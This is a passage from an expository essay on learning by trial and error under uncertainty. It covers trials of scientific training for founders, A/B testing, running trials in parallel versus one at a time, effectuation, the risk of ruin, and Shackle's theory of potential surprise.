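Even a hypothesis that seems to succeed can mislead. In *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, a 2022 LessWrong post, John Wentworth recalls working as a data scientist at a start-up that wanted more people to complete its sign-up pages. The team tried many changes and occasionally found one that made a difference of about 10%. Wentworth later discovered that the company's servers slowed down several times a day, and that these delays drove people away, affecting sign-ups far more than any design change had.

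Some of the earlier results then meant something else. For example, the team had sometimes changed the order of two screens and concluded that visitors cared more about one screen's content than the other's. But the new order had put an extra screen before the slow one, which hid the delay. (Wentworth says he forgot the real figures and made up the ones in the story, but he remembers that the delays mattered far more than anything else.) The team had a mechanism in mind and the result appeared to support it, so Tan's rules would not have caught the mistake. Rewriting the screens because of that conclusion would have wasted the team's time.

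Wentworth's remedy is to record as much as possible, with tools such as microscopes and server logs, instead of only answering one yes-or-no question. With enough measurements, people can sometimes separate causes that a single comparison mixes up. Suppose fewer people sign up while a company is backing up its data. If sign-ups are no lower during backups than at other times when the servers are equally slow, the backups probably reduce sign-ups only by slowing the servers. Working this out requires a record of server speed as well as of sign-ups and backups.

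Wentworth goes further and argues that people who understand an experiment well enough to know what it measures can usually predict the result, so they learn almost nothing from it. This is an exaggeration, because researchers can understand what a vaccine trial measures without knowing whether the vaccine works, and the yes-or-no answer may be all a health minister needs.

One of the post's own examples supports the opposite view. The physicist Richard Feynman told of an experimenter who wanted rats to go to the third door from wherever he released them. The rats kept returning to the door where they had last found food. He painted the doors alike, then changed the smell, then covered the corridor so that the rats couldn't see the laboratory, but none of this worked. Finally he found that they could tell by the sound of the floor, and he stopped them by putting the corridor in sand. Wentworth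 uses the story to argue for measuring many things. But the experimenter found the cause through a series of small, stated guesses, removing one suspected cause at a time and checking whether the rats still returned to the same door.

Measuring more variables produces more correlations by chance. If the conservationist records twenty features of her glasshouse that have nothing to do with the moths, and tests each at a threshold that chance alone would pass 5% of the time, she has a 64% chance of at least one false finding. She can deal with this by treating each finding as a hypothesis for a second trial, which a false one has only a 5% chance of passing. An open-ended first trial followed by a planned second one is therefore often better than either alone, if she can run both.

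### Teaching founders to predict

In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues tested whether working from hypotheses helps founders. They randomly assigned 116 Italian start-ups to two groups and followed them for about a year. Both groups had ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether an idea was feasible. One group also learned to do this as a scientist might, by forming and testing hypotheses.

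Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, combined that trial with three more, covering 759 firms in total. Two groups of founders learned the same techniques, such as interviews, surveys and a one-page chart of a business. The "scientific" group also had to explain why the parts of the business should create value for customers, derive hypotheses from that theory and test them. The other group could use the techniques however they liked. The same instructors taught both groups, at separate times so that the founders didn't mix.

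A founder in the London trial, for example, believed that customers understood little about technology and wanted only to solve a particular problem. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices and others simply as memory cards. The first kind sold much better, and the cards came to make up a third of his business. Tan recommends this kind of experiment, but Wentworth's warning applies to it too, since customers searching for the name of their device may have found those cards more easily.

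Interviewers telephoned the founders about every four weeks, for up to sixteen months in Italy and nine in London. The table shows how much the scientific training changed the average firm's total revenue and the chance that a founder abandoned the project.

| Trial | Firms | Abandoning the project | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | 3.5 points higher | €10,799 higher |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | 9.6 points higher | €1,517 higher |
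| Turin, 2018 | 132 | 15.8 points higher | €3,254 higher |
| London, 2019 | 261 | 9.7 points higher | €12,228 higher |
| All four | 759 | 9.8 points higher | €6,999 higher |

The most consistent result is that the scientific group abandoned their projects more often, which happened in every trial. About a third of all the founders gave up. The 2016 trial also found that the scientific group changed their product or target customers more often, but the later trials did not replicate this. In the combined sample, the group was more likely to make one such change (by 8.3 percentage points) and less likely to make more than two (by 3.7 points).

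The evidence on revenue is weaker. Average revenue was €15,754, but one firm took in almost €1.5 million and many took in nothing. Revenue varied so much that two groups of 380 firms could easily differ by €6,000 through luck alone. After adjusting for instructors and differences between trials, and allowing for similarities among firms taught together, Camuffo and colleagues estimate a 3% chance that luck alone would produce so large a difference. A different method of analysis might give a different result. Of the four trials, only Turin's result is statistically significant on its own at the usual 5% level.

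Giving up more often is good only if the founders gave up on the right projects. *Unleashing the value of a "scientific approach" to entrepreneurship* (Camuffo, Gambardella and Teodorovicz, 2026), a review of the research, cites an analysis of the second Milan trial and the Turin trial that linked the extra terminations to judging more accurately what projects were worth. But nobody can observe how an abandoned project would have turned out.

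The training's effect on behaviour was also modest. It raised the average score for how much founders used theories and tests by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

### Whether the reason matters

In these trials, founders in the scientific group learned to theorise and to test at the same time. Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues (2025), in *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?*, separated the two with 151 agricultural entrepreneurs in Tanzania. All of them learned to state hypotheses and test them on customers, and half also learned to work out first why the idea should create value. The two groups therefore differed in roughly the way that "higher contrast will bring more clicks" differs from the same sentence with Tan's "because" added.

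The course used the example of an entrepreneur who hopes to sell bottled gas to city households that spend 20–30% of their income on charcoal. Without a theory, she lists her assumptions about customers and the product and checks them one by one. With a theory, she asks why people still use charcoal. They may not know that gas is cleaner, they may find it too expensive, or they may have nowhere to buy it. Each explanation implies a different business. Her tests suggest that people can afford gas but can't pay for a full cylinder at once, so she tries letting them pay as they go.

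The two groups abandoned their projects at similar rates. Over the study, average profit was $1,494 higher among founders trained to theorise, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Their revenue was $1,548 higher, but that difference was less certain. The trained founders also seemed more likely to change the core of the business and its day-to-day operations together. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a founder with a theory sees how a change in one part affects the rest. Seeing this would help the drinks firm, which had to change its recipe, container and outlet at the same time to reach its best product.

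The results call for caution because the founders trained to theorise already had higher average revenue before the course, $1,088 in 2020 compared with $664 for the other founders, although a gap that size could be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues also left four firms with exceptionally large sales out of the main comparison, three of them in the group trained to theorise.

The 2026 review by Camuffo and colleagues describes a similar but larger study of eight trials with 1,556 entrepreneurs in eight countries. Founders who learned both to theorise and to experiment had 1.7 times the sales growth of those who learned only to experiment, and experimenting alone brought no clear short-term benefit. This favours experimenting with a reason, which supports Tan's demand for a mechanism. It is weaker evidence against Chin, because founders who learned only to experiment still checked assumptions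 they had written down, rather than acting first and then asking what they had found.

One result fits Chin's view that hypotheses suit a later stage. A separate analysis of the London trial compared the logarithms of the firms' revenues, so that a few large sellers didn't dominate, and found no overall benefit from the scientific training. Firms with well-developed businesses did better with the training, while less developed firms did worse. In interviews, founders of the more developed firms seemed to use the method to fine-tune a theory they already had. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, more developed businesses also gain more in the short run. A founder who knows little about her market may spend her effort building a theory out of guesses. But even the less developed firms in London already had a business or a plan for one, so they were further along than the person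 sent to China.

### Testing two versions of a website

Firms with websites can test ideas very cheaply by randomly showing each visitor one of two versions of a page. This is called A/B testing, and Wentworth's team was doing it. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, followed 35,000 start-ups worldwide from 2015 to 2018, with weekly data on their websites and their use of A/B testing software. At the start 7.6% used the software, and 16.75% used it at some point during the period.

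Start-ups that adopted the software had about 11% more page views afterwards and introduced new products at a 9% to 18% higher rate. They also had more weeks with no visitors and more weeks with over 100,000. Younger firms tended to fail faster, while older ones were more likely to grow large. *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (2022), the published version, estimates that performance improves by 30% to 100% after a year of use.

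Koning and colleagues didn't assign the software at random, so a firm may have bought it because it was already growing or had just hired better managers. They compared firms before and after adoption and ran several further checks, which reduce this worry but don't remove it. The gap between 11% and 30–100% also suggests the size of the benefit depends a good deal on how one measures it.

The results give some support to simple yes-or-no tests, since an A/B test compares two versions on a measure chosen beforehand. They also suggest that easy testing encourages people to think of more things to test, which may matter more than the tests themselves, since a firm has to think of two pages before it can test which is better. But a busy website comes close to an ideal explorable space, because it has thousands of visitors a day, results come quickly and mistakes do little harm.

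### Whether anyone has compared the two

The closest comparison is a trial of 308 Italian founders, run online in 2020 and published in 2025. One group received the scientific training. Another learned "effectuation", in which founders rely less on prediction, focus more on what they can control, and shape the venture together with partners who commit to it. A third received general training. Compared with the general group, the scientific group was 6.4 percentage points more likely to give up and the effectuation group was 5.3 points less likely, though the second difference is less certain. The scientific and effectuation groups both reported obtaining slightly less information than the general group.

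The way founders approach the unknown therefore seems to affect whether they persist, but the results that Camuffo and colleagues report from this trial don't show which group was right to give up or carry on, or which noticed more things it hadn't expected. Effectuation also differs from Chin's method, since a founder can gather partners without asking his four questions.

Critics have long said that founders who theorise first will overlook "unknown unknowns", possibilities they don't know they are missing. Camuffo and colleagues reply that a founder trained to think scientifically should expect the theory to be incomplete, and can replace it entirely when something unforeseen happens. In their 2024 paper they suggested that the training makes founders more alert to things that could go wrong, which would explain why more of them gave up. Each side could be right about some founders. None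 of the trials described here counted the surprises each group noticed. Camuffo and colleagues call for more trials that compare methods in different conditions, and acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from a small group of researchers that includes them.

An experiment that counted the unexpected effects each team found would come closer to settling the question. Researchers could build a simulated market or glasshouse with hidden side effects and randomly assign teams to three groups with the same time and budget. One group would write down a hypothesis, a mechanism and the lesson from each possible result before every trial. Another would act first, then answer Chin's four questions in writing. The third would get no instructions. To test whether the methods suit different stages, half of each group would start with a good description of the simulated world and half with almost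 none. If Chin is right, the teams that act first should find more of the hidden effects when they know almost nothing, and lose that advantage when they know more.

The researchers should count how many hidden effects each team finds and how many of its reported effects don't exist, since a team that reports everything will have more of both. They shouldn't ask the teams to list possible outcomes beforehand, because this might lead the teams that act first to form hypotheses.

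A simulation can contain only surprises that its designers have thought of, so researchers would also need a trial with real ventures. Measuring success by revenue would make that trial expensive. If revenue varied as much as it did among the 759 firms, each group would need about 2,200 firms for an 80% chance of detecting a €7,000 difference. It would be cheaper to have independent judges compare what each founder knew after three months with what a panel of outsiders had listed at the start, without telling the judges which method the founder had used.

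## Running many trials at once or revising one trial at a time

A conservationist with several ideas for getting rid of prickly pear can test them in two ways. She could put goats on one patch, burn another and spray a third in the same month, then keep whichever method works best. Or she could start with goats and change the breed, the fencing or the season after each result until the cactus is gone. People call both trial and error. Running the trials together helps because she has several attempts to choose from, whereas revising one method helps only if she learns enough from each result to improve the next attempt.

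### Ten tries at one in ten

Suppose she has ten methods, each takes a month to try, and each has a 10% chance of working whatever happens with the others. If she tries them all at once, the chance that every one fails is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%, so she has a 65% chance of at least one success. If she tries them in turn and stops at the first success, her chance is still 65%, but she needs fewer tries:

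average number of tries = (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ÷ 0.1 = 6.5

She also takes 6.5 months on average instead of one. Small batches fall in between.

| Schedule | Average tries | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at once | 10 | 1 |
| Five at a time | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Two at a time | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| One at a time | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Running trials two at a time takes about half as long as running them one at a time and uses hardly any more trials. If each trial costs $10,000, running ten at once costs about $35,000 more on average than running ten in turn, and saves five and a half months. That is worth the extra money if a month's delay costs more than about $6,300, as it might if the cactus is spreading.

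Economists worked on this trade-off in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that parallel work suits projects where nobody knows enough to pick an approach and there is too little time to try them in turn. Nelson thought that people with more time should do more background research before starting development. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, a study from the late 1960s, adds that managers can use parallel work to keep their options open and to guard against an unsatisfactory result.

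RAND's researchers concluded that the benefit of extra trials falls quickly after three or four. This is a fair rule when every attempt produces something usable and attempts differ only in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of four attempts is on average about one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) better than a single attempt, and the best of ten is only about half a standard deviation better than the best of four. But if most attempts fail completely, the benefit falls more slowly. If each method has a 10% chance of working, the fifth still adds 6.6 percentage points to the conservationist's chance of success.

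So far she has learned only to cross a method off the list when it fails. Suppose instead that she keeps to goats and learns enough from each failure to raise her chance on the next try by two percentage points, from 10% to 12%, then 14%, and so on. She now has an 88% chance of succeeding within ten tries, and she needs 5.5 tries on average. She can't improve in this way if she runs ten trials at once, because she sets them all up before seeing any results.

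### Tries that fail together

The 65% depends on the ten methods succeeding or failing independently. Suppose she instead tries ten strains of moth, and there is a 20% chance that moths of this kind can survive the local winter. If they can, each strain has a 50% chance of controlling the cactus. So each strain has a 10% chance overall, as each method did before, but the chance that at least one works is only 20%.

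| What she tries | Chance for each | Chance that at least one of ten works |
|---|---|---|
| Ten strains of moth that share one weakness | 10% | 20% |
| Ten unrelated methods | 10% | 65% |
| Ten keys, exactly one of which fits the lock | 10% | 100% |

With the moths, she would do much better to test one strain at a time. After four failures, the chance that the moths can survive the winter at all has fallen from 20% to about 1.5%, so she should probably stop. If she plans to stop after four failures, she has a 19% chance of success and tests 3.6 strains on average. Testing all ten would raise her chance of success by only about one percentage point. With ten unrelated methods, four failures would not change the chance that the fifth works.

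### Complexity and influences nobody foresaw

In *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management* (2002), Pich, Loch and De Meyer asked which method a project needs, beginning with projects that need neither. The builders of a cruise ship at St Nazaire have to coordinate hundreds of subcontractors, but they know the tasks and roughly how long each one takes, so they can plan the work and leave some slack in the schedule.

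Planning can fail in two ways. A project may be complex, meaning that so many influences interact that a team can't work out the best course of action even if it can list them all. Or the team may be unaware of some influences altogether. (Pich and colleagues call this "ambiguity", but it is unawareness and not the unknown odds that Ellsberg studied.)

They found both problems at Ladera Ranch, a housing development in Southern California, where a team moved millions of cubic yards of earth. The team didn't know beforehand how moist the soil would be in each place. Digging in one place affects filling in another, and there were far too many combinations of soil conditions to write a plan for each, so the team met weekly and replanned. Occasionally workers came across prehistoric ruins or a rare species, which no plan had covered.

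When a project may be affected by influences that nobody foresaw, Pich and colleagues recommend learning, which means watching for results that don't fit the team's picture of the project, then changing the picture and the plan. When a project is complex, they think the team may have to run several attempts and keep the best, since it can't calculate the best one in advance. They cite computer scientists who found that, on large and complex problems, many simple searches from random starting points beat more sophisticated methods.

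For example, when the drinks firm improved its product one change at a time, it reached a profit of $10 million from four of its eight possible starting points and got stuck at $6 million from the other four. One starting point chosen at random therefore gives a 50% chance of finding the best product, and three chosen independently give an 87.5% chance.

Pich and colleagues turned to biology to check that they had not missed a method. Some species follow fixed instructions, such as growing fur in winter. About 5% can learn, and others produce many varied offspring, of which a few survive. Pich and colleagues took this as evidence that no other basic method exists, since evolution has had three billion years to find one. That is weak evidence about project managers, who can do things evolution can't, such as asking someone who has done the job before. Pich and colleagues also admitted that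 nobody yet had precise rules for choosing between the methods.

In *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, Sommer and Loch (2004) simulated teams searching a rugged landscape to find when they should run trials in parallel and when they should revise one attempt. When the teams knew every influence, the best number of parallel trials rose with complexity, as computer scientists would expect. When some influences were hidden, the best number could fall as complexity rose, because the trials became less informative. Teams that faced hidden influences and couldn't run their trials in realistic conditions did better by revising one attempt.

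De Meyer, Loch and Pich (2006) explain in *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty* that a team on a simple project can overlook one influence and still make the right decisions about the others, but on a complex project the overlooked influence may change what the right decisions are.

Suppose the drinks firm doesn't realise that the outlet matters. It tests all four combinations of recipe and container in supermarkets, where the sweet drink in cans does best, and then launches that drink in restaurants. There it earns $2 million, the least of the four. If selling through restaurants had added or subtracted the same amount for every drink, the firm would still have picked the best one from the supermarket test.

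A firm that launched the sweet drink in cans in restaurants would recover if it kept revising the product. Switching to bottles would raise its profit from $2 million to $5 million, and changing the recipe as well would raise it to $10 million. The firm could instead have tested all four drinks in restaurants and found the best one immediately, without understanding why outlets matter. Parallel trials can therefore identify the best option despite an influence nobody has thought of, as long as that influence is present in both the trials and the final use.

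Sometimes cost rules out running many trials at once. De Meyer and colleagues describe Circored, a new process for turning iron ore into briquettes in hot, pressurised hydrogen. Its developers built one full-scale plant because several would have been far too expensive, and started it up in February 1999 with detailed lists of risks. Few of the listed problems occurred, but unlisted ones kept appearing. For each repair, workers had to cool the plant for days, remove the explosive gas and heat everything up again. The company replaced the project's leaders in the spring of 2000, and the plant reached full operation a year later. Fixing problems one at a time worked, but the managers had promised a plan and their superiors judged them by it.

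### Fifty-eight start-ups in Shanghai

Sommer, Loch and Dong (2009), in *Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies*, compared these predictions with the performance of 58 start-ups in Shanghai. Ordinary risk planning was enough for simple start-ups that faced few unforeseeable influences. Where such influences were important, revising goals and actions as information arrived had the highest potential. Where the business was also complex, parallel attempts did better, if the founders could wait to choose until they had seen how each performed in the market.

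That proviso matches the simulation. Still, 58 firms is a small sample for comparing several methods in several conditions. An even split across the four combinations of high and low complexity and foresight would leave fewer than fifteen firms in each, to be divided again by method. The founders also chose their own methods, and running several products until the market results for all of them are in takes money. Founders who did so may have been better funded to begin with, which may explain some of their success.

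Later research has tested part of the theory under more controlled conditions. In *How Do You Search for the Best Alternative?*, Sommer, Bendoly and Kavadias (2020) had people look for solutions to problems of varying complexity, either together or in "nominal" groups, whose members work separately and then pool their findings. Collaborating groups could search more effectively on simple problems, while nominal groups did better on complex ones, which fits the idea that complex problems call for several independent searches. Producing more solutions didn't consistently lead to better performance, so the number of trials alone is a poor measure of a search.

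Other researchers have built on the theory without testing it directly. *Complexity uncertainty reduction strategies and project performance* begins by assuming that a strategy helps only if it matches the project's complexity, which is roughly what the Shanghai study was meant to show.

### One wheat or many

Tan recommends portfolios of small experiments, which are parallel trials, for people who don't know all the possible actions or outcomes. Sommer and Loch found that under those conditions a team may learn little from parallel trials unless it runs them in realistic surroundings. A glasshouse is not very realistic, and if birds in the open countryside eat the moths, the conservationist will get the same wrong impression from every glasshouse in her portfolio. She could run fewer glasshouses and fence off some open ground instead.

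She can also revise her experiments without going against Tan's advice. De Meyer and colleagues recommend combining the two methods when both trials and revisions are cheap, so that a set of small experiments evolves over time. They also suggest that when a project is complex and has many hidden influences, a team may need to learn from a single attempt first, then start parallel trials once it understands the project a little better.

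Tan uses wheat as a comparison. Most farmers fill a field with a single variety, which grows best in a narrow range of conditions. Others sow a "population", a mixture of genetically different varieties. In a hot or wet year, the plants that suit the weather do well while the rest struggle. These farmers adjust the flour by pulling out the kinds of wheat they don't want, and they accept not knowing at sowing exactly which wheats they will harvest.

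A mixture can lower the average yield. Suppose a single variety yields 8 tonnes a hectare in an ordinary year and 1 in a drought, and a mixture yields 6 and 4. If droughts come one year in five, the single variety averages 6.6 tonnes and the mixture 5.6. The mixture has the higher average only if droughts come more than two years in five. A farmer who would go bankrupt after a harvest of 1 tonne may sensibly choose the mixture anyway, like the pauper who turns down Bernoulli's lottery ticket. A mixture can also adapt only with the varieties already in it. If all of them are vulnerable to the same new fungus, the farmer is in the same position as the conservationist with ten strains of moth.

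Tan uses the wheat to introduce "generative uncertainty", which leaves room for new things to appear and helps the useful ones grow. He gives three principles for creating it. One is to set guardrails, which are limits that people agree on beforehand and within which they are free to try anything. Rethink, a charity on whose board Tan sits, works to reduce food waste and provide safe meals. Its staff first negotiated what they were willing to sacrifice for those goals, and decided among other things not to copy other charities. They then tried company partnerships, central kitchens, branded food outlets and a certificate for restaurants.

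Tan's next principle, emergence, means making it cheap to start unproven ideas. Far East Plaza, a shopping centre in Singapore, has many tiny, awkwardly shaped units that established shops don't want, so new fashion businesses could afford them. Many failed and were replaced, while successful ones spread into neighbouring units or moved to smarter premises. The third principle, flexible support, means finding out what people need before deciding how to help them. CreateHere, a five-year programme in Chattanooga, Tennessee, asked residents and possible newcomers what they lacked. It then offered small grants, planning courses and mortgages that it would forgive on certain conditions, and helped start over a hundred businesses and other organisations.

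These examples explain the principles well, but Tan chose places that had done well. Many shabby shopping centres do not, and some of Chattanooga's hundred businesses might have started without CreateHere. A portfolio also looks different to the people inside it. Far East Plaza's landlord has many shops and can let another unit when one closes, but a shopkeeper who has put all her savings into one of them is running a single trial, much like Knight's founder whose company is one of twenty to its promoter.

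### Different enough, as far as anyone can tell

Farmers know which varieties are in the mixture and can compare them. The conservationist has no such list of possible actions, so she can't measure how different two of her trials are. For example, goats and fire look very different, but both depend on the landowner's permission.

She can find some of her trials' shared weaknesses by taking the trials in pairs and asking what single thing would make both fail. If she can easily name something, such as a refusal from the landowner, the two are more alike than they look, and she should add a trial that would survive it, such as one on public land. She will find only the weaknesses she can think of this way. She could find more by asking several people to propose trials separately, as the nominal groups did, since people who talk first may settle on the same assumptions.

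The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows the value of a trial that differs from the others in a way nobody yet knows is important. Its scientists first planned a plutonium bomb in which a gun would fire one piece of the metal into another. In 1944 they discovered that plutonium made in reactors gives off too many stray neutrons for any version of the gun to work. A smaller group had already been studying, for other reasons, a design in which explosives crush the plutonium from all sides, and the project switched to it.

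### Who stops a trial

What ends a trial depends on where it takes place. The weather ends trials in the wheat field, and customers and the rent end them at Far East Plaza. In a company, the decision is usually made by a manager, who may have proposed one of the trials.

Pich and colleagues would end a trial once it clearly can't match another, and have teams share their results as they go. They would also reward everyone for the overall success, since no team can control whether its approach turns out to be the best. Without shared rewards, teams have a reason to hide what they know from one another. But when everyone shares the reward, nobody has much reason to argue for ending their own trial.

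Choosing when to pick a winner is harder if teams revise their attempts as they go. Suppose one product earns $5,000 a month from the start, and another earns $2,000 in its first month and $1,000 more each month after that. A manager who keeps only the leader after three months makes the wrong choice, because the second product earns more per month from the fifth month on. *Myopia of Selection* models this difficulty for whole populations of organisations and examines whether selection works less well when the organisations are themselves adapting. A manager could compare how fast the products are improving, but three months of sales is not much to judge a trend from. The rules for slot machines don't help much here, because Gittins's theorem assumes that an option changes only when somebody plays it, and a rival product may improve or lose its market while nobody is selling it.

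Managers may also stop the wrong thing for reasons unrelated to evidence. In *The Tension Between Flexible Goals and Managerial Control in Exploratory Projects*, Loch and Sommer (2019) report that supervising managers are reluctant to let a project's goals evolve and tend to tighten their control instead. In *Lost Roots*, Lenfle and Loch trace the emphasis on control to the history of project management, which came to mean carrying out moderately new projects with a clear mission.

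Managers who run several trials at once can combine them or add new ones halfway through, instead of keeping the best and ending the others. In 1941 scientists knew of seven ways to separate the rare kind of uranium that a bomb needs from the common kind. The Manhattan Project ended up using three, and by 1945 it was running the three plants in series, with each taking uranium that the one before had partly enriched. Lenfle argues that most research on parallel work has overlooked this, because it treats the approaches as a fixed list from which a manager selects.

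### Starting from what is in the kitchen

So far the conservationist has known her goal and been unsure only of her methods. In effectuation, which one of the Italian trials taught to founders, the goal is open too. The management scholar Saras Sarasvathy, who described effectuation in 2001, compared a cook who chooses a menu and then buys the ingredients with one who makes something from what is already in the cupboards. Like the second cook, an effectual founder starts with what she has, which is who she is, what she knows and whom she knows, and asks what she could make from it.

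Sarasvathy contrasted this with "causation", in which founders choose a goal, then look for the best means of reaching it. Effectual founders decide how much they can afford to lose instead of estimating how much they might gain. They look for partners who will commit something early instead of analysing competitors, and they try to make use of surprises. Sarasvathy reasoned that to the extent people can control the future, they don't need to predict it.

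Effectuation resembles revising a single attempt, except that the founder may also change its goal. De Meyer and colleagues describe a company that did this, though not necessarily for Sarasvathy's reasons. Ihrpreis.de, a German internet firm founded in 1999, let customers name the price they would pay. When interest in consumer auctions faded, it began writing software for industrial customers and built a search engine for travel agents. One investor complained that it was like funding a sausage factory and hearing that it now made fighter planes. The travel business then shrank, and the founders closed the firm in 2002, early enough to return half of the investors' money. It is unclear from this one case whether a more persistent firm would have lasted longer.

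Critics question both the evidence for effectuation and the theory itself. Sarasvathy asked 27 expert entrepreneurs to think aloud while solving problems about an imaginary product. All had long experience and had taken at least one company public. The study therefore left out founders who worked effectually and went bankrupt, and Tan's study of leading kitchens has the same weakness of sampling only successes. In 2015 Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper argued in *Effectuation as Ineffectual?* that the approach was underdeveloped as a theory and that researchers had tested it too little.

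Starting from one's own means also makes trials similar. A cook who starts with her own kitchen and friends might try packed lunches, then cooking classes, then catering for weddings. All three depend on her cooking, her health and the same circle of customers. Partners can bring in other means, so she has reason to look for them beyond the people she already knows.

If she can lose $5,000, the rule of affordable loss allows her to run five trials at $1,000 each, one trial that she revises five times, or a single trial that uses up everything. To choose among these, she still has to judge how much she would learn from each result and whether the trials would fail together. The rule also works only when she can limit the loss beforehand. She can do that with packed lunches, but the conservationist can't do it with moths released in open country.

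## Trials that cannot be repeated or undone

Trial and error depends on people being able to try again after a mistake, so it works badly when one mistake can prevent further trials. A conservationist who releases moths in open country can't get them back, and if the release goes wrong, it may also be the last trial she can run.

### A small danger, many times over

Suppose a firm worth $1 million can run a trial that earns $20,000 99% of the time and bankrupts the firm 1% of the time. The average gain is $9,800 (99% of $20,000, less 1% of $1 million), and multiplying that by a hundred trials gives $980,000. But the firm's chance of surviving all hundred is 0.99^100, or 37%, so it has a 63% chance of going bankrupt along the way.

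A firm that runs a hundred trials gains only $98,000 on average, because if it goes bankrupt it loses its earlier winnings and misses the later trials. It has a 37% chance of ending with $3 million and a 63% chance of ending with nothing. The figure of $9,800 per trial is a good guide for an investor who owns a hundred such firms and has each run one trial, but a poor one for a firm that runs all hundred itself.

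In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), the essayist and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb and his co-authors use "ruin" to mean a loss from which nobody can recover. They argue that people who keep taking a small chance of ruin, even one in ten thousand, will eventually be ruined. They conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

Ruin is inevitable if every trial carries the same danger and the trials never stop. But if people learn enough from each trial to halve the danger of the next, and the danger starts at 1%, the total chance of ruin stays below 2% however long they continue. Someone who runs only ten trials, each with a one in ten thousand chance of ruin, faces a total danger of about 0.1%.

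A record without disasters is limited evidence of safety. By the statistical rule of three, after n trials without a disaster, the true rate could plausibly still be as high as 3 ÷ n. A hundred clean trials are therefore compatible with a rate of about 3%, since at that rate a hundred clean trials in a row would happen about 5% of the time, the usual threshold for ruling something out. Lowering the limit to one in ten thousand would take 30,000 clean trials, all under the same conditions as the ones to come.

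Ruin makes the record even less useful, because anyone who is still running trials has not yet been ruined. Taleb and his co-authors say that evidence of ruin arrives too late to use. Their example is the 2008 financial crash. Economic data had been so steady since the 1980s that economists called the period the "great moderation", while financial firms were becoming more dependent on one another.

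Taleb and his co-authors are less strict about nature. They treat its ordinary variations as practically safe because the Earth has survived trillions of them a day for three billion years, and "otherwise we would not be here". But if the Earth had not survived, nobody would have been here to observe it.

### Decisions that destroy their own conditions

The British economist George Shackle (1903–92) thought that people cannot learn from some decisions by repeating them, even when the decisions succeed. Peter Earl and Bruce Littleboy's biography, *G.L.S. Shackle* (2014), quotes his example of Napoleon, who could not fight the battle of Waterloo a hundred times and count how often the Prussians arrived too late. If Napoleon had won, he would not have needed to fight it again for a long time, and after losing he could not. Shackle called such a decision a "crucial experiment", and by "crucial"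 he meant a parting of the ways.

Shackle also called these experiments self-destructive, because a person who makes a crucial decision changes the circumstances that led to it. A firm that launches a new kind of product provokes its rivals to respond, which closes off some possibilities and creates others, so any second launch takes place in a changed market. Shackle accepted probability for dice and for the claims that an insurer can pool, but thought it meant nothing for a crucial decision.

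*Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) applies this idea to the British government's response to Covid-19. Early in 2020 the government spent about two weeks modelling the spread of the virus before imposing a strict quarantine. Derbyshire cites an estimate that acting one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. The government could still impose a quarantine after the delay, but it had lost the chance to contain the outbreak with little harm.

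Shackle was right that Napoleon could not learn the odds by repeating the battle. But Knight conceded that people can always form a loose class of similar cases, and that applies here too. A general could ask how often armies had won by attacking before the enemy's allies arrived, and the British government could look at countries that the virus had reached earlier. Shackle's argument is strongest where a decision changes what people would count, as when a firm creates a new market.

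### Measuring surprise instead of probability

Shackle proposed that people making crucial decisions should replace probability with "potential surprise". They ask how surprised they would be if an outcome happened and they still saw the world as they do now. In Derbyshire's version, the answer runs from 0, for something perfectly possible, to 10, for something they believe impossible. They reach the answer by considering the obstacles to the outcome.

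The conservationist might judge the release of her moths like this, using the same scores for how good each outcome is as before.

| What the moths do | Score | Potential surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Settle on the cactus | 100 | 0 |
| Die out | −20 | 0 |
| Settle on native plants | −200 | 4 |
| Something she hasn't thought of | unknown | 2 |

Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total. A person can therefore consider two incompatible outcomes perfectly possible, and when she thinks of a new one, she can add it without having to revise her ratings of the others.

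To choose, she picks the good outcome and the bad outcome that most grip her attention, given their size and how surprising they would be. She might pick success (100) and damage to native plants (−200). She then asks what unsurprising outcome would affect her as much as each of these. Success has a surprise of 0, so it stays at 100, while −200 at a surprise of 4 might feel like −120 at a surprise of 0. She compares 100 and −120 with pulling up plants by hand, which she scores at a steady 40. Shackle had no formula for this final step, because it depends on how she feels about gains and losses.

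Derbyshire thinks this solves the problem of how much probability to reserve for "something else", which people tend to underestimate. When people are asked how likely they are to be late tomorrow, they often give a lower figure than the sum of their separate figures for oversleeping, traffic and meeting a friend on the way.

The unlisted outcome still has no score, and the conservationist has discarded information. Suppose two roulette bets pay the same prize, but one wins on 18 of the 37 pockets and the other on 19. She would not be surprised to win or lose either bet, so Shackle's method treats them as equal, although the second is better. Her judgements are also hard to check. Someone who gives every outcome a surprise of 0 can never be shown to be wrong, whereas a forecaster who gives everything a 50% chance gets a poor Brier score if others can do better.

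So the method is better for widening the list of outcomes than for choosing between actions. Derbyshire doesn't want it to replace risk analysis, and suggests applying it through scenario planning. Shackle regarded the scenarios that the oil company Royal Dutch Shell developed in the 1970s and 1980s as his theory put into practice. In a randomised trial that Derbyshire and colleagues published in 2025, people planning scenarios named more extreme values when asked for surprising ones than when asked for "extreme, yet still probable" ones. Derbyshire notes that the trial was not a direct test of Shackle's theory. The trial also doesn't show that the people who imagined more extreme values would make better decisions.

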